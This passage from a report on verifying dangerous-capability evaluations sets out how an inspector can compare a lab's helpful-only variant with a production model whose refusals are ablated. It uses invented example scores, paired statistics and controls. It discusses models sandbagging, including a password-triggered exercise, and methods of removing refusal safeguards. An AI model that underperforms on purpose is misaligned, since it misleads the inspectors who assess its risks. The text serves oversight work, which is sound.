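An inspector with enough access can use both methods by giving the same tasks to the production model, the developer's helpful-only variant and a copy of the production model edited to remove refusals, then comparing the three scores. The variant can fail because the developer trained it badly or dishonestly, while the edit can fail because the inspector chose a poor refusal direction or the model resists ablation. These problems are largely separate, so a gap between the variant's score and the edited model's score suggests which method to check.

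### An illustrative inspection

The figures in this example are invented. The inspector brings 200 dangerous tasks and 200 harmless ones of similar length and difficulty. As a control, it also tests the production model with a random direction removed instead of the refusal direction.

| Model tested | Dangerous tasks refused | Dangerous tasks solved | Harmless tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production model | 120 (60%) | 52 (26%) | 160 (80%) |
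| Helpful-only variant | 4 (2%) | 84 (42%) | 156 (78%) |
| Edited production model | 16 (8%) | 110 (55%) | 158 (79%) |
| Production model, random direction removed | 116 (58%) | 54 (27%) | 160 (80%) |

The variant refuses less often than the edited model but solves fewer tasks. The variant's four remaining refusals can account for at most 2 points of the 13-point gap.

The inspector can also test the variant on the 52 dangerous tasks that the production model solved, since refusals did not affect those results. A faithful variant should solve nearly all of them. Suppose a second run of the production model solves 48 of the 52, the edited model also solves 48, and the variant solves 37. Four failures are then ordinary variation between runs, but the variant's 15 failures suggest that it lacks some of the production model's ability.

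### Testing whether the gap is real

If the two sets of results were independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.42 × 0.58 / 200 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 200) ≈ 0.050

The 95% interval for the 13-point gap is about 3 to 23 points, which is 1.96 standard errors either side. This calculation allows for one model getting easier tasks by chance, which cannot have happened here because both models attempted the same tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore recommends a paired analysis, which compares the models task by task.

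| | Edited model solved | Edited model failed |
|---|---|---|
| Variant solved | 74 | 10 |
| Variant failed | 36 | 80 |

The models had the same result on 154 tasks, so the whole gap comes from the other 46. If b is the number only the variant solved, c the number only the edited model solved, and n the total, the paired standard error is

√{[(b + c)/n − ((c − b)/n)²] / n} ≈ 0.033

The interval narrows to about 7 to 19 points. McNemar's test uses the same 46 tasks. If the models were equally able, each of these tasks would be as likely to favour one as the other, and a split at least as uneven as 36 to 10 would occur less than twice in 10,000 inspections. Taylor and colleagues used this test in their sandbagging exercise to confirm that a password raised a model's score. Pairing can help more than it does in this example. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that in controlled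 experiments pairing can reveal differences several times smaller.

Even with pairing, 200 tasks is a fairly small test. In one of Miller's worked examples, a test of 198 questions has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 13.2 points if each model answers every question once. With ten answers to each question, it has the same chance of detecting a gap of 7.5 points. Repeated attempts take time, but the laboratory may also benefit, since Charnock and colleagues expect more time and access to reduce both false alarms and missed dangers.

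Related tasks can make the interval misleadingly narrow. If five tasks concern the same pathogen, a model that knows little about it may fail all five. Miller found that allowing for such groups made the standard error three times larger on a reading test with several questions about each passage. In the example, if the 200 tasks formed 40 groups of five and each model's results were always the same within a group, the interval would widen to about −1 to 27, and the inspector could no longer rule out that the models were equally able.

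An inspector can check its error estimates by running the production model twice and comparing the results as if they came from different models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of null test and cites a finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40–60% too small. If the two runs differ by more than the calculated error allows, the error estimate is too small, and the gap between the variant and the edited model may just be random variation.

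### Controls for the edit

The harmless tasks test whether the edit damages the model. In the example, the edited model solved 158 and the production model 160. If their results differed on 20 tasks, the paired confidence interval runs from a loss of about 5 percentage points to a gain of about 3, so any damage on such tasks is probably small.

The harmless tasks have to resemble the dangerous ones in form. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) tested six open-weight models on 1,000 MMLU exam questions, with either the refusal direction or a random direction removed. No score moved by more than 2.1 percentage points. But the models could write only four tokens per answer, so the test could not measure damage to long reasoning. Yamaguchi and colleagues found much larger losses when models had to reason before answering. An inspector who plans to test the model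 on long agent tasks should therefore use long, harmless agent tasks as the control.

The random direction tests whether the refusal direction matters or whether any disturbance would have the same effect. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes making one by drawing a random number for each dimension and scaling the result to length 1. In a space with thousands of dimensions, this direction will almost certainly be nearly at right angles to the refusal direction. The researchers studied a related direction, linked to a model declining to answer, and found that random directions had no systematic effect on how often it declined, though they ran this control only once.

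Removing a random direction may disturb the model too little to be a fair control. In a model with 8,192 numbers per activation, the part of an activation that lies along a random direction is typically only about 1/√8,192, or roughly 1%, of the activation's length. The part along the refusal direction may be much longer, in which case removing it disturbs the model more. A fairer control subtracts a random vector of the same length as the part that the refusal edit removed.

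According to Isaac and Gervais, an inspector has not validated its refusal direction if a random edit works as well as the intended one. In their own experiment, a random edit did work as well on the security tasks. The inspector can still count any tasks the model solved, because a correct answer shows ability whatever prompted the model to attempt the task. But it cannot treat the edited model's failures as a sign of the model's limits.

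### Reading the scores

If the variant scores clearly below the edited model, as in the example, its training may be incomplete, or it may be sandbagging or a substitute for the declared model. Damage from the edit cannot explain the gap, because it would lower the edited model's score. The inspector should read the variant's answers to the 36 tasks that only the edited model solved. Refusals would point to incomplete training, while confident errors would be consistent with sandbagging, a weaker model or damage from training.

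The gap does not prove that the laboratory cheated. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, notes that models with safeguards sometimes outscore versions without them. An OpenAI model did so on two such tests, possibly because training the other version to comply had damaged it. The inspector could ask for a better variant, evidence of how the laboratory made it, or permission to fine-tune the production model.

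Suppose the scores are reversed, with 55% for the variant and 42% for the edited model. The edit may have left some refusals in place or damaged the model. If the edited model refused 30 tasks and the variant solved 24 of those, refusals would explain nearly all of the 26-task gap. If the edited model refused hardly any tasks but did worse than the production model on harmless ones, damage would be the more likely explanation. If the results fit neither pattern, the inspector should check whether the host applied the edit correctly and whether the laboratory gave the variant extra training. In the meantime, the inspector should rely on the higher score, since the laboratory evidently has a model that can do the tasks.

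The inspector should decide in advance how large a gap between the two scores it will tolerate, and claim agreement only if the whole confidence interval for the gap falls within that limit. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a small test would miss most differences. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also fixes its limits in advance. With a limit of 10 points and about 46 disagreements in 200 tasks, the scores would have to be within about 3 points of each other to show agreement. A gap of 5 points would establish neither agreement nor a difference.

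If both scores are high, the inspector has shown the capability, provided that the model did not find or memorise the answers. A score of 55% on 200 tasks has an interval of about 48% to 62%, which describes how the model would do on similar tasks. NIST distinguishes accuracy on the questions asked from accuracy on questions of that kind. The inspector needs no statistical assumptions to report that the model solved 110 of the tasks, but must assume that the 200 are representative to claim that it would solve about half of all such tasks.

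If both scores are low, the model may be unable to do the tasks, or both tests may have suffered from the same problem, such as removed knowledge, sandbagging, a poor scaffold or a hidden system prompt. Training a sandbagging model to comply can lower its score, as it did on most tasks in Taylor and colleagues' exercise. The most promising next step is to fine-tune the model on correct examples of the tasks.

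### Why a high score is stronger evidence

A failure has more possible causes than a success, and a rough calculation, again with invented numbers, shows how much this matters. Suppose the inspector initially gives the model a 50% chance of having the capability. If the model has it, there is a 20% chance that a shared cause, such as sandbagging, hides it from both methods. Otherwise, each method separately has a 30% chance of missing it. The probability that a capable model scores low on both is

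0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3² ≈ 0.27

With one method, the probability would be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44. The second method helps, but less than it would if the failures were independent. More methods with the same weakness could not bring the probability below 0.2.

Suppose also that a model without the capability has a 2% chance of scoring high on at least one test, perhaps because the answers leaked. A high score on either test would raise the inspector's estimate of the probability that the model has the capability from 50% to about 97%, enough to report the result with confidence. Two low scores would lower the estimate only to about 22%, which is too high to rule the capability out.

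### Wording the conclusions

Isaac and Gervais match each pattern of results to the strongest claim it supports. For example, if refusals fall but the score does not rise, the tester may claim only that refusals fell. An inspection report could do the same.

| Result | Wording an inspector could defend |
|---|---|
| Variant clearly below edited model | "With its refusals suppressed, the declared model solved 55% of the tasks. The supplied variant understates this ability. We have not established why." |
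| Edited model clearly below variant | "The laboratory has a model that can solve 55% of the tasks. Our edit did not bring out this level of ability in the production model." |
| Both high and in agreement | "The model can solve about half of the tasks in this test. Two different methods gave this result." |
| Both low and in agreement | "Neither method brought out the capability. We cannot conclude that the model lacks it." |

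The first two statements hold only if the inspector has confirmed which model it tested. None of the statements is an accusation that the laboratory cheated, which would need separate evidence, such as a failed identity check or a record of the laboratory deliberately training the model to underperform.

### What published standards require

No published evaluation standard appears to require a second, independent method of elicitation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the European Code of Practice requires at least state-of-the-art elicitation, which should minimise deception by the model and the risk of underestimating its capabilities. The Code's examples include fine-tuning, tools and better prompts, but a developer could use all of these on one version of the model without comparing it with another.

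STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, comes closer. It recommends testing models both with and without safeguards, and asks developers to disclose how far refusals affected the results. It also asks them to report results under alternative conditions, such as different safeguards or tools, or to state that they ran no such tests. But STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer that used a single method could still comply fully by describing it well.

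Company policies vary in how well they justify their methods. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 50% on this point because its framework listed prompting, fine-tuning and software tools as ways to overcome refusals, but offered no evidence that these would match a real attacker's efforts. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces a draft guide, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge".

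Two rival governments would therefore have to agree on their own rules for comparing the scores. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state which results would establish a dangerous capability or rule one out, and whether they set those conditions before testing. In an inspection, both sides could agree before anyone saw a score on what score would cause alarm, how large a gap between scores to tolerate, and how to word each result. The laboratory would then find it harder to dismiss a high score, and the inspector could not present a low one as proof of cheating.
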